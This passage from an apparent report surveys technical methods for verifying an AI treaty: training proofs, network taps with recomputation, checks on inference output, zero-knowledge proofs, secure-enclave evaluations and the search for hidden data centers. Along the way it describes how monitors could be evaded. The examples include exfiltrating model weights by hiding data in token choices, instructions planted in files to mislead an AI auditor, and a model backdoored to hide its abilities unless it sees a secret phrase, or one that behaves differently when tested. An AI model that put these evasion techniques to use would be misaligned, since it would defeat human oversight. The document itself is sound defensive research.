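*zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes another system, which processes many layers and steps of training together instead of one after another. For a network with 10 million weights, Liu and Sharma cite a time of less than a second per step, while *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) gives tens of seconds. That network is about 200 times smaller than the one Liu and Sharma trained. In June 2026, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) still described work on proofs of training as beginning to produce prototypes.

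*zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proofs of how well a finished language model performs on text that an auditor has chosen. For models with up to 13 billion weights, the proofs take 131 seconds to produce for the operations covered and less than half a second to check. They don't cover the training steps, so the computation needed to produce them doesn't depend on how long training took. A treaty could use these proofs to check a limit on performance, but not to check whether a model took 10^25 or 10^26 operations to train.

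### Proving that no other run took place

Even a perfect proof of training only establishes that a particular model came from a given run. The states in the treaty example also need to know that no undeclared run crossed the threshold. A data center with 20,000 chips can perform about 2.5 × 10^26 operations in a year. If the prover documents a run of 5 × 10^25, the rest of the year's capacity is enough for two runs at the threshold. The prover could also truthfully document a run that stopped at 9 × 10^25 operations, then secretly continue training a copy of the model.

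Shavit's design deals with this by requiring an explanation for every snapshot on the sampled chips, whether or not it came from a declared run. To draw a fair sample, the verifier needs a directory of who owns each chip. Shavit thinks governments could start one at the factories, since fewer than two dozen in the world could make suitable chips in 2023. But companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips by then, many without the necessary security features, and governments may not be able to find them all. A cheat could use untracked chips for the forbidden run, but might need several times the 8,000 in the example because these chips are slower.

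## Recording data-center traffic and recomputing samples

A secretly trained model is of little use to a state until the model, or at least its answers, can leave the data center. A verifier could therefore monitor the cables instead of the chips, using network taps, which copy the traffic on a cable. The company that runs the Frankfurt stock exchange already uses 60 taps to time-stamp and record its traffic, and telecom companies use them for lawful wiretaps.

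A recording alone doesn't show what the chips were doing, so the verifier can pick a random part of it and have the declared work rerun (recomputation) to see whether it produces the same traffic. Cankaya's working paper combines taps and recomputation in a design for two states that don't trust each other's chips. Cankaya asks readers to point out errors in the draft.

### One request through the system

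Suppose a customer sends a question to a chatbot that runs in a declared data center. The operator has divided the chips into pods of a few hundred each, and data can enter or leave a pod only through cables with taps on them.

1. The question enters the pod, the chips compute an answer, and the answer leaves by the same cable. The tap receives both as part of one long stream of bytes, mixed with file transfers, maintenance commands and other customers' requests.
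2. The tap hashes the stream in chunks and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The prover receives a copy of the hashes and recomputes them from its own record of the traffic, to make sure that the tap sent nothing else.
3. The prover keeps the contents, along with a manifest of which hashes belong to which job.
4. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. It sends its choice to an isolated room inside the data center, over a link that carries signals only inward.
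5. The prover supplies the contents behind those hashes, together with the model and settings. Computers in the room check the contents against the hashes, rerun the job and compare the answers. They can also check whether the job was allowed.
6. If the computers agree, both sides receive the verdict. When nothing is wrong, it can consist of just the hashes that the computers checked.

A prover who can't produce contents that match the hashes fails the check. If the contents match but the rerun gives a different answer, the prover may have lied about the job or the equipment may be faulty. If the computers in the room disagree with each other, the check is inconclusive and the two sides investigate.

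If each pod holds 400 chips, the forbidden run in the treaty example would need 20 pods. These pods would have to exchange their updates through the tapped cables, and the prover would have no declared job to explain that traffic.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) works out the tap in more detail. One problem is that a hash doesn't keep a very short message secret. Chatbots often send their answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each in a standard wrapper. There are only about 200,000 possible tokens, so the verifier could hash every possible message in advance and match each recorded hash to its token. Putting ten or more tokens into each hash would make this impractical. The paper also estimates that a data center with 100,000 chips would have to store up to 1,260 petabytes of message contents a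 year. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the price of such a data center.

### Splitters and duplicate computers

Because the tap handles the prover's secrets, the prover will suspect that a tap supplied by the verifier leaks them. But the verifier has to rely on the tap's reports, and will suspect that they are false if the prover supplies the tap.

Cankaya proposes using an optical splitter, which in its simplest form is two glass fibers fused together so that light entering one leaves through both. It contains no electronics to sabotage, and either side can examine it under a microscope. A splitter on the tap's outgoing line lets the prover see the same hashes that the verifier receives.

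The light could still carry a hidden message, for example in its exact timing. The prover therefore runs a relay that turns the light into an electrical signal and back, and sends it on at times the prover chooses. Because the relay could change the hashes, a second splitter returns a copy of the relay's output to the verifier's tap. The setup is elaborate, but Cankaya expects off-the-shelf parts to be enough.

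Ordinary network traffic also contains fields that can hold almost any number, and a prover could use them to smuggle data out. A gateway next to the tap would overwrite these fields with random numbers. Neither side must control the random numbers, so each side commits to a number of its own, both reveal theirs, and the gateway combines the two.

The isolated room would hold at least three computers from different suppliers, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. They would all receive the same data, and nothing would leave the room unless their outputs matched. A mismatch would therefore block the output if the verifier's computer tried to leak a secret or the prover's computer falsely reported compliance. A computer could still leak one bit by disagreeing on purpose, so the two sides would have to agree on how many faults to tolerate.

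These computers can use AI chips that nobody trusts. A small, simple device gives the chip the inputs but not the prover's claimed answer, so a sabotaged chip can't copy that answer.

Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the room. Cankaya calculates that 100 chips set aside from a fleet of 200,000 could prove about 11,000 requests a day, based on speeds measured on a 13-billion-weight model. If every proof passed, the verifier could be 95 percent confident that less than 0.028 percent of requests broke the rules. But these proofs use whole-number arithmetic, which doesn't exactly reproduce the rounding on an AI chip.

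### Why a rerun can give different numbers

Rounding is a problem for every kind of rerun because it makes the result depend on the order in which numbers are added. Suppose a computer rounds each result to three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1000 and then adds another 4, it rounds 1004 down to 1000 both times and ends with 1000. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds 1000, it rounds 1008 up to 1010. AI chips keep more digits, but the order still affects their results. That order depends on the type of chip, the software version and the batch size, which is how many requests the chip handles together.

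The differences are tiny, but when two possible next tokens are almost tied, they may lead a rerun to pick the other one, and the rest of the answer can then change. In one experiment, a large model answered the same prompt 1,000 times with all deliberate randomness switched off and gave 80 different answers.

If a verifier accepts such mismatches, the prover could hide messages in the choice of tokens, or alter the software to fit undeclared work onto the same chips, without being detected.

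### Accepting answers that almost match

A language model gives every possible next token a score. The software adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, so anyone who has the seed can generate them again. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, use this to work out which token the model should have picked, and then calculate

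gap = total for the expected token − total for the token the prover reported.

The gap is zero when the two tokens match, which they did more than 98 percent of the time. Rounding occasionally causes small gaps, but the wrong model causes more and larger ones, so the verifier averages the gaps over many tokens. Checking an answer takes less computing time than generating it, because the verifier can feed in the whole answer at once and typically process three to five times as many tokens per second.

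Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with 8 billion to 30 billion weights, generating about a million tokens in each of nine configurations per model. They mainly wanted to catch companies that secretly serve a compressed copy of the model they advertise. Under a treaty, a prover might do the same to free chips for hidden work. With false alarms limited to 1 percent, the method separated heavily compressed models from models served as advertised almost perfectly after 300 tokens. When only the model's working memory was compressed, the method needed roughly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. If the prover also sends a short summary of the model's internal numbers, two tokens are enough to catch heavy compression, but the summary can't be used to verify that the model chose those tokens.

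The method was weaker when honest answers could come from several types of chip. For the largest model, the average gap then did not reveal a small change in how randomly the model chose words. Giving more weight to rare, large gaps made the change detectable. The tests included only a simple attempt to fool the detector, so they don't show how well it would work against a state.

In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) calculated how much information a cheater could hide by choosing among the tokens a verifier would accept. If the verifier would accept either of two tokens at some point in an answer, the choice can carry one bit, but if only one token is acceptable, it can't carry any hidden information. Adding this up over the whole answer gives a limit that holds for any way of encoding the message. On a model with 30 billion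 weights, the limit was below 0.5 percent of what the text could otherwise carry. The false-alarm rate is below 1 percent according to the paper's abstract and 0.01 percent according to its main text.

Stealing a model through its answers would therefore take at least 200 times as long. For a one-terabyte model and a terabyte of traffic a day, that is more than 200 days instead of one. But a big data center sends far more text. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that with 200,000 chips at full capacity, the remaining freedom adds up to 40 megabits per second, enough to send out the same model in under three days.

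Rinberg and colleagues left open how to combine the evidence from many tokens. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (October 2026), Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr tried raising an alarm at the first token that the 2025 method labeled dangerous, but this flagged nearly all honest traffic. Their own test accumulates evidence across answers and keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen limit. It caught all the simulated leaks by attackers who didn't know the seed, but missed some of the slower ones by attackers who did. The second case is the one that matters for a treaty, because a prover that runs its own servers would normally know the seed.

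### Getting exactly the same numbers

The verifier wouldn't have to accept any mismatches if honest reruns always matched exactly, as they did when Srivastava and colleagues rounded off extra digits. Another way to get exact matches is to make every chip add numbers in the same order. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) does this so that a customer can hire two companies for the same job and, if their results differ, find out which is wrong. A referee uses hashes to find the first training step on which the companies disagree, as in Srivastava's method, and then finds the first operation they disagree on within that step. The referee reruns only that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing needed to run the model. In the isolated room, a simple device that both states had inspected might settle disagreements this way.

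The fixed order slows the chips down. On Nvidia's A100, training a model with a billion weights took 67 percent longer, so a data center would do only 60 percent as much work in the same time. Fine-tuning a model with 8 billion weights took 126 percent longer. The true slowdown is probably larger, because Arun and colleagues compared their software with ordinary software at the same high numerical precision, and companies usually train with faster, less precise arithmetic. Their software also works on only one chip at a time so far.

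*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) describes a method that lets chips add numbers in whatever order is fastest and records enough information to repeat that order. The record must include the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, the way the work was divided among chips, and the batch size. Only the batch size changes while the model is running, so the prover usually has to log just one extra number per step. When all these were the same, repeated runs matched in every bit, even on different chips of the same type. The exceptions came from software in which parts of the chip add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. In these tests, that happened only with some ways of handling compressed weights.

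The verifier doesn't need the same type of chip either. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and imitates how several Nvidia chips round numbers. It reproduced parts of a model with 4 billion weights exactly, and in one test all 71 million intermediate numbers matched. The check of the whole model covered only one type of chip and texts of up to 250 tokens. On the H100, one operation on a very short text used proprietary Nvidia code that the program doesn't imitate, and the program got 38 percent of that operation's numbers wrong. Most leading models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token, and the program doesn't yet handle these.

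Rounding can even help the verifier. If the prover adds an undeclared request to a batch, the batch size changes, which can alter the last digits of the other answers. But in Cankaya's tests, this effect disappeared when the chips read prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens. It would also disappear with the Chinese company DeepSeek's software for its V4 model, which gives the same results at any batch size. A treaty might therefore have to require software whose results depend on batch size.

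The reruns wouldn't need much hardware. For a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, checking 3,200 typical requests a day would take about 30 large server processors, assuming imitating the chips makes the work ten times slower. Those checks would have a 96 percent chance of catching a prover who misreported one request in a thousand. Checking ten times as many requests, each much longer, would take about 2,750 processors.

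The objection that a treaty would have to force companies into slow, deterministic computing looks fairly weak for inference. Earlier software that removed the effect of batch size reduced a chip's output by about 20 percent, but DeepSeek reports a negligible loss, and Cankaya's approach works without removing the effect. The question is less settled for training, because some common training software adds numbers in the order they arrive. Alternatives exist, but Cankaya's experiments didn't cover training.

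### What engineers have built

Amodo's pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips combines network taps with DiFR. It is the closest so far to a working version of the whole chain, but Amodo gave no test results when it announced the pilot. The firm is also working on packet hashing and tap design. It has compared types of tap for signal loss, delay and reliability, and is now studying whether splitters work on the very fast links between AI chips.

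The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues designed exists only as a Python simulation, which handled about 39 megabits per second. A data center with 100,000 chips might send out 8,000 times as much. Other researchers have built a similar device that cleans traffic at 100 gigabits per second, so speed is probably not the main obstacle. But that device runs on a reprogrammable network switch, and a treaty would probably need simpler hardware that is harder to sabotage.

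Amodo has also begun early-stage experiments on memory wipes. The verifier fills a machine's memory with random data, then asks for random pieces of it under a deadline. If the machine holds all of the verifier's data, it has no room for the weights of a secret model. A cheater could store some of the data on another server, but fetching it would take one or two microseconds, compared with about a tenth of a microsecond from the machine's own memory. Cankaya estimates that wiping a pod's working memory would take tens of minutes and wiping its solid-state drives would take hours. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a device on the network can use timing to identify which server's memory an answer came from.

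### Training traffic, leaks and installation

Small pods suit inference because the chips that run a model together can all be in one pod, so their heaviest traffic doesn't have to pass through a tap. A large training run needs more chips than a pod holds, so its updates must also travel between pods, over much faster links than those that carry questions and answers. The verifier can either tap those fast links and record random samples, or draw the boundary around the whole cluster and see only what goes in and out. A tap that splits light leaves less of it for the receiver, which is why Amodo's work on fast links is important here.

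Rerunning training also takes more computation. Suppose a run at the treaty threshold has a million steps. One step then takes 10^20 operations, about 26 times as many as the daily sample of 3,200 requests. At the speed assumed in the example, rerunning that step would take about 70 chip-hours on AI chips, but roughly two years on an ordinary processor emulating them.

Even for inference, the prover has to explain everything that leaves the pod. Much of the traffic is maintenance, file transfers and the like, and Cankaya doesn't yet know how much of it an operator could reproduce on demand.

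Data could also leave without using the network cables, for example as radio signals or small changes on the power lines. Filters, shielding and jamming can reduce such leaks, and Cankaya thinks that getting them below a kilobit per second is much more realistic than stopping them completely. At that rate, a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to get out. But the same rate allows about 10 megabytes a day, or several thousand pages of text, so a secret model could still be run inside the building and its answers sent out. The limits are stricter in the isolated room, where the verifier's computers handle the prover's secrets and even a few leaked bits could matter. That room might need only three racks, which makes it easier to guard than a whole data center.

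None of this works if one unrecorded cable bypasses the taps. Cankaya proposes guards, cameras and random inspections, and would let either side remove a splitter at any time and take it to a laboratory. The design doesn't yet cover how to install or power the equipment safely, even though a prover would have the best chance to add a hidden connection during installation.

### What the next demonstration should include

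Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a first gateway in a few months and test it with one server answering requests and another rerunning samples. That would show whether the parts work together. A rival government would want a harder test, with several tapped pods serving a large mixture-of-experts model and a real training job spread across them. Two teams should each bring their own hashing devices and computers for the isolated room, and install everything while a red team tries to add a hidden cable.

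After that, the red team should play the prover and try to run undeclared training, slip extra requests into batches and hide data in answers while knowing the seed. The operators should publish how often they caught each trick, how many false alarms they had in several weeks of honest traffic, how much traffic they couldn't explain and how much the system slowed the chips.

The red team should also play a dishonest verifier. The operators could put a random thousand-bit string in the isolated room and see how much of it the red team gets out.

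## Checking claims about a model without seeing its weights

The example treaty only requires states to declare large training runs. Two rivals might also want rules about what happens to a model afterwards. Baker and colleagues suggest that states might need to verify that powerful models come into wide use only after someone has evaluated their risks and judged them manageable. Suppose the two states agree not to deploy a model until it has scored below a danger threshold on a test of how much it would help someone build a biological weapon. The prover would have to support these claims:

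- the test ran on the model in question and not on a weaker one;
- the model scored below the threshold;
- the model that customers now use is the one that took the test.

A verifier with a copy of the weights could check all of this, but it would then have the model too, and no rival would agree to that.

### Tying the claims together with a hash

Before the test, the prover gives the verifier a hash commitment to the weights. The software that runs the test and the software that later serves customers each hash the weight file they load. If both hashes match the commitment, the tested weights are the ones in use. MIRI suggests requiring such a match, which could catch a prover who submits a weaker model for the test.

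The prover has to commit to a model before it learns the questions. Otherwise it could first train the model to do badly on those questions.

The commitment is usually the top hash in a tree of hashes. A program cuts the file into pieces, hashes each piece, then hashes the hashes in pairs until only one is left. The prover can later show that a single piece belongs to the committed file without revealing the rest. For a file with a billion pieces, the proof requires only about 30 hashes in addition to the piece itself.

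Any change to a model's weights changes their hash, even if the model behaves almost identically. Companies often compress a model before they deploy it and update it later, so the states would have to test the exact version that customers will use and repeat the test after every update. The same weights can also behave differently with other instructions, filters or tools, so the prover should commit to those as well.

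The hash only identifies a file, so the verifier still needs evidence that the test score and the customers' answers came from that file. Rerunning the work in an isolated room, as in Cankaya's design, is one way to get that evidence. Cryptographic proofs and protected hardware are the main alternatives.

### How a zero-knowledge proof of inference works

In a zero-knowledge proof of inference, the verifier knows the commitment, the prompt, the answer and usually the model's general design. The weights and all the model's intermediate values stay hidden. The proof shows that the committed weights, given this prompt, produce this answer.

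Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. If the prover claims that A × B = C, a verifier who can see the tables doesn't have to redo the multiplication to check it. It can pick a list of random numbers, r, and test whether

A × (B × r) = C × r.

If C is wrong anywhere, the two sides will almost certainly differ. For tables with 10,000 rows and columns, this check takes 300 million multiplications of single numbers, while multiplying A by B in the ordinary way takes a trillion. Proof systems use a related check on tables that the prover has committed to and the verifier never sees. They work backward through the model, starting at the answer and ending at the prompt. For steps that aren't multiplications, the prover shows that each input-output pair is in a fixed list of correct pairs.

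Checking the proof takes little computation, but producing it takes a lot because it has to cover nearly every intermediate number the model computes. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) counts about 600 billion such numbers and 700 billion lookups for a model with 32 billion weights processing one text of 16,384 tokens. These don't all fit in a server's memory at once.

The proofs also use whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock, so a result that is wrong by exactly one full turn would look correct. Solberg had to work out bounds for every step to rule this out. Using whole numbers also changes the model slightly. Solberg's version of the 32-billion-weight model agreed with the ordinary version on the most likely next token at only 86.3 percent of positions. Whole-number versions of two newer models scored within two percentage points of the originals on standard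 tests of knowledge and mathematics, so the loss may be acceptable. But the prover would have to test and deploy the whole-number version, because the proofs would not apply to the original.

### What a few hundred proofs would cost

In 2024 a system called zkLLM took about 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports a later measurement of 388 seconds for a 7-billion-weight model, and 2.4 seconds to check the proof. The 2025 systems ran on ordinary processors and are hard to compare. *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, reports about 22 seconds for the small model GPT-2, while a preprint cited in noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports 150 seconds per token on a single processor core for an 8-billion-weight model.

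Progress in 2026 was much faster. Solberg's system proves 4,096 tokens of the 32-billion-weight model in 92.5 seconds on one chip, for 6.4 cents. On 2 November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which works on a model that has 401 billion weights and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. According to Solberg, whose system competes with it, FlashProve handles about 111 tokens per second on one Nvidia H100, in windows of 1,024 tokens.

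A verifier that samples 300 pieces of work would need the following chip time:

| System | Weights in the model | Tokens per proof | Time for 300 proofs on one chip | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion | 2,048 | 67 hours | yes |
| Sable (2026) | 32 billion | 4,096 | 7.7 hours | no |
| FlashProve (2026) | 401 billion | 1,024 | under 1 hour | yes |

At the price Solberg assumes, about $2.50 per chip-hour, the 300 proofs would cost roughly $170 with zkLLM, $19 with Sable and $2 with FlashProve. A state could easily afford this even if proofs for a leading model cost a hundred times as much. Proving an entire test of a thousand questions, each 4,096 tokens long, would take one chip about 26 hours with Sable and cost $64.

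Proving every inference still takes too much computation to be practical. A FlashProve proof takes 70 to 95 times as much computation as the inference itself, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. A data center that needs 20,000 chips to answer its customers would need another 1.4 to 1.9 million to prove every answer.

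Proving only a sample of answers takes less computation, but it works only if the verifier can choose the sample from a complete list of answers. Otherwise the prover could run a forbidden model for some customers and offer proofs only for the rest. The network taps described in the previous section could provide such a list.

The new systems also differ in how much of an answer they check. By default, a FlashProve proof covers a single token, the one the model considers most likely after the text in the window. Suppose 1 percent of answers come from a forbidden model that picks the same next token as the approved one 80 percent of the time (an invented figure). A one-token check then exposes a forbidden answer only one time in five, so 300 checks have a 45 percent chance of catching the substitution instead of 95 percent. Getting back to 95 percent would take about 1,500 checks, which is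 still less than four hours on one chip. An optional FlashProve mode checks every token by a looser standard, but it doesn't check random choices between tokens. Sable checks the whole answer, including the random choices and whether the model stopped where it should have. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) also covers every generated token, and its proofs are zero-knowledge.

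Sable gains speed by giving up some secrecy. Each proof reveals a little about the calculation, and Solberg estimates that a secret model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs, so he recommends the present version for models whose weights are already public. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* gives up more secrecy for more speed. The prover commits to all the intermediate numbers and opens only those along a random path through the model, which takes milliseconds instead of minutes. But every check reveals some of the weights, and one path can miss a change elsewhere in the model.

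FlashProve is the better fit for a treaty because it hides the weights. A computer has checked the proof, written in the language Lean, that FlashProve's protocol is secure. Its developers have tested the programs that implement the protocol but have not proved them correct. Anthropic says that proofs like FlashProve's could help verify compliance with rules for pacing AI.

In all of these systems, the prover sees the test questions because it has to run the model on them. Each test is therefore safe to use only on models that the prover committed to before seeing the questions.

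### Secret models and secret tests

A verifier has good reasons to keep its test secret. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, points out that a test of knowledge about biological weapons may contain dangerous knowledge, and that a prover who knows the questions can prepare the model for them. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call the problem of protecting both sides "mutual privacy".

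Both sides could check which software a trusted execution environment is running, then send it their encrypted secrets. The software would release only the score.

In 2024 OpenMined tried this with staff from the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic. Nobody risked a real secret. GPT-2, which is public, stood in for Anthropic's model, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's questions. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe the procedure:

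1. Each organization put its file on its own server, along with a made-up version in the same format.
2. A researcher used the made-up versions to write the test code, and submitted it with rules for how it could use the real files.
3. Both organizations read and approved all the test code. They could also check that the protected machine was running the software they expected.
4. The real files went over encrypted links to a rented Microsoft server with an Nvidia H100 chip. The code ran, the researcher received the result, and the machine shut down.

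This took 28 minutes. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the result took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run, even though they were all on the same call.

The pilot kept the institute's questions from Anthropic and the model's weights from the institute. But the researcher could see the model's entire design, which a company would normally want to hide. The pilot also didn't show whether the method works on many chips at once, where the timing of messages between chips could leak secrets. Nor did it test whether the setup could withstand an attack, because Trask and colleagues were mainly interested in trust, ease of use and staff time.

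Harack writes that the approach "could be applied at scale today" for commercial models. Five questions to GPT-2 are weak evidence for this claim, but later work has made it more plausible.

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a pilot that Google announced in August 2026. It involved real secrets on both sides, since the testers couldn't see the model's weights and Google couldn't see the test prompts. Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller models. The nonprofit AVERI tested it with prompts that no model had ever processed, from a reserve kept by the benchmark organization MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts about harmful content.

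*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the pilot's technical report, doesn't give the model's scores, but it does describe the gaps in the pilot's security. The two sides wanted to keep parts of their code secret as well as their data. The plan was to let hidden code use only functions from an approved list, none of which could send data out. But Google's model relied on the company's own secret functions, and replacing them would have been too much work, so AVERI had to accept some code it couldn't inspect.

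AVERI also had to trust Google as the operator of the machine. The security argument for protected hardware assumes that the cloud company and the chip manufacturer won't conspire against the user. But Google also owned the model, and its services signed and checked the statements about what the machine was running. That may be fine for a cooperative test of a commercial product, but in a treaty it would mean accepting the prover's word about what its own machine was running.

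Checking larger models this way looks feasible. Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, ran a model with about 744 billion weights in protected mode on eight Nvidia H200 chips, using a tool that copies the model's internal signals for study. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports that protected mode slowed this work by 33 to 38 percent. Most of the slowdown came from the way the tool runs the model. McCann-Sayles and Verma, whose company Tinfoil supplied the platform, put the slowdown for ordinary inference at 5 to 7 percent, which is negligible compared with the slowdown from cryptographic proofs.

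The verifier has to trust the hardware, but researchers have already extracted signing keys from such processors with cheap equipment. Harack would not rely on it against the United States or China and, for state secrets, would instead use the jointly checked facility proposed in the Oxford-led report. It would also let the verifier bring a secret test, but nobody has built such a facility yet.

### An AI auditor limited to one-word answers

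Some treaty questions can't be answered with a score. A verifier might want to know whether a training program contains code for an undeclared second run, or whether a company's safety records match its report. Inspectors would normally read the files, but then they would also learn everything else in them.

*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) proposes that a language model inspect the prover's files on the verifier's behalf. The model runs inside a trusted execution environment. The verifier sends it questions, and it can list, search and open the files to answer them. A simple filter blocks any reply other than "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Arms control experts have designed similar barriers for warhead inspections, in which a device measures something secret and shows the inspector only a yes or a no.

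A choice among four answers carries at most two bits of information. With a limit of 40 questions,

information revealed ≤ 40 × 2 = 80 bits.

Eighty bits per session is far too little to copy a model's weights, or even a 256-bit encryption key. But four sessions would allow 320 bits, so the limit has to apply to all sessions together. Some secrets are also much shorter than 80 bits. A single "true" could reveal that a data center works for the navy. The prover would therefore want to see the questions in advance and refuse some of them, but the verifier would learn something from each refusal.

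Rowstron tested the system on the published code of 21 computer science papers, treating the code as secret. The verifier, also an AI system, had to determine whether each codebase did what its paper described and whether the paper's results came from that code. Each audit took 20 to 85 minutes. When Rowstron gave the verifier the wrong paper, it correctly answered no to both questions every time. With the right papers, it gave a few unexpected negative answers, but these seemed correct when a person checked them.

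The system was less consistent on matters of judgment. Three other questions were whether the code was complete and tested, whether it was of production quality and whether its cryptography was correct. The answers shouldn't depend on which paper the verifier has, but 18 of the 63 changed when Rowstron swapped the papers. The experiments also only simulated the protected hardware, and the auditor sent what it read to Google's Gemini 3 over the internet. A smaller model could run entirely inside the protected area, but would probably make more mistakes.

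The prover can also try to manipulate the auditor by hiding instructions in the files, such as a comment telling it to ignore errors. Rowstron doesn't claim to prevent this, but the prover has to commit to all the files beforehand, and both sides sign a running hash of everything the auditor reads, so a successful trick leaves permanent evidence. That could deter a company that might later have to open its files in court. It would deter a state less, because the evidence stays in the prover's own files and no court can make a great power hand them over.

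### When the proof is valid and the model is still dangerous

Even a perfect proof that a model scored 12 out of 100 is of little use if the test is poor. MLCommons warns that doing well on its AILuminate benchmark, the source of AVERI's prompts, doesn't mean a model is safe, only that the benchmark hasn't found critical weaknesses. MIRI considers the whole science of evaluation immature and writes that, in 2026, AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them. A low score shows what the model did with the prompts and tools used in the test, and users may later find more effective ones.

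The prover could also train the model to give useless answers about biological weapons unless the prompt contains a secret phrase. If the prover then committed to these weights, passed the test and deployed the same file, every hash and proof would be correct. A model might also learn to recognize tests and behave differently in them without anyone intending it. Tools like the one Pour Demain used might help, because they let an auditor look for knowledge inside the model that its answers don't show. Pour Demain's measurements show that such tools can run on protected hardware, but not that they would find an ability someone had deliberately hidden.

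A commitment also can't stop anyone from changing the model after the test. If the prover trains it further and serves the new version from declared machines, the hash no longer matches and sampled proofs will eventually expose the change. But the prover could instead modify a copy on undeclared chips. It would need relatively few of them, because further training usually takes far less computation than the original run.

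## Finding undeclared chips and data centers

A prover could let inspectors tap every cable in its declared data centers and still carry out the forbidden run in a building it never declared. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide enforcement into monitoring known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. They expect finding hidden chips to be the first of these to fail as a violation requires less computing.

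### How large a hidden site would be

Suppose a cheat wants to cross the example threshold of 10^26 operations in under a year with Nvidia's B200, a chip from the Blackwell family. The figures for overhead and cost below come from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how that research group estimates the size of AI data centers. The assumptions are:

- Each chip sustains 10^15 operations per second on average, including interruptions. That is 2.5 times the rate in the earlier examples, which suits the older H100.
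- Each chip draws 1.2 kW at full load, and the rest of the computing equipment raises this by a factor of 1.74.
- Cooling and power losses add another 40 percent at peak.
- The site costs $38 million per megawatt of computing equipment, including the chips.

Then

time = 10^26 / (number of chips × 10^15) seconds

peak power = number of chips × 1.2 kW × 1.74 × 1.4.

| B200 chips | Equivalent number of H100s | Peak power | Time to reach the threshold | Cost |
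|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1,000 | 1.2 MW | 7.9 years | $32 million |
| 4,000 | 10,000 | 12 MW | 9.5 months | $320 million |
| 40,000 | 100,000 | 117 MW | 29 days | $3.2 billion |

These assumptions give 0.84 kW of computing equipment per H100-equivalent, close to the 0.81 kW implied by Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI's Stargate site in Texas.

The middle row is the most worrying because a 12 MW site has about a hundredth of the power of the largest known AI data centers, yet could finish the run in less than a year. Chinese chips would make such a site easier to spot because they need more power for the same computing speed. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a data center in Inner Mongolia gets the equivalent of 81,000 H100s from 170 MW of computing equipment. At that efficiency, a cluster as fast as the middle row's would need about 29 MW and cost nearly $800 million.

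The threshold matters even more. MIRI's draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, and 32 B200 chips, which would fit in a shipping container, could perform that many in a year.

### What satellites can see

AI data centers look different from warehouses because they have rows of cooling units, backup generators and usually an electrical substation. Epoch AI has used these features to map 96 sites. It estimated on 3 December 2026 that its map included 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 79 percent.

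Epoch AI concentrates on large, recent data centers and isn't trying to list every one, so the missing half aren't necessarily sites it looked for and failed to find. But its searches usually start from company announcements, news reports or permits, which a verifier wouldn't have for a secret site. For instance, its researchers found Amazon buildings in Mississippi by scanning images of a county after reading that the company had data centers there.

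The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concludes that satellite images are good for following construction at a known site but poorly suited to finding an unknown one. In one case study, a company in the United Arab Emirates announced in April 2025 that the steel structures of a new data center were complete. Images from that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion around August. A verifier could catch a false statement about a declared site in the same way.

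In 2025, Joshua Clymer wrote a program to recognize data centers in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognized every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. This is only one study, and intelligence agencies may do better, but smaller data centers are harder to tell apart from other buildings. A 10 MW site usually has large cooling towers or chillers, which look odd next to a building of only 2,000 square meters. At 1 MW, the cooling equipment resembles what hospitals and supermarkets have on their roofs.

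The 12 MW site is just above the size where Clymer's program started to miss sites, and none of this assumes that anyone is trying to hide. A state that is hiding chips could put them in a much larger factory that already has cooling towers. Some companies' data centers have no obvious cooling equipment even though the companies aren't hiding anything. Epoch AI notes that a standard Amazon data center has no visible fans outside and can still hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

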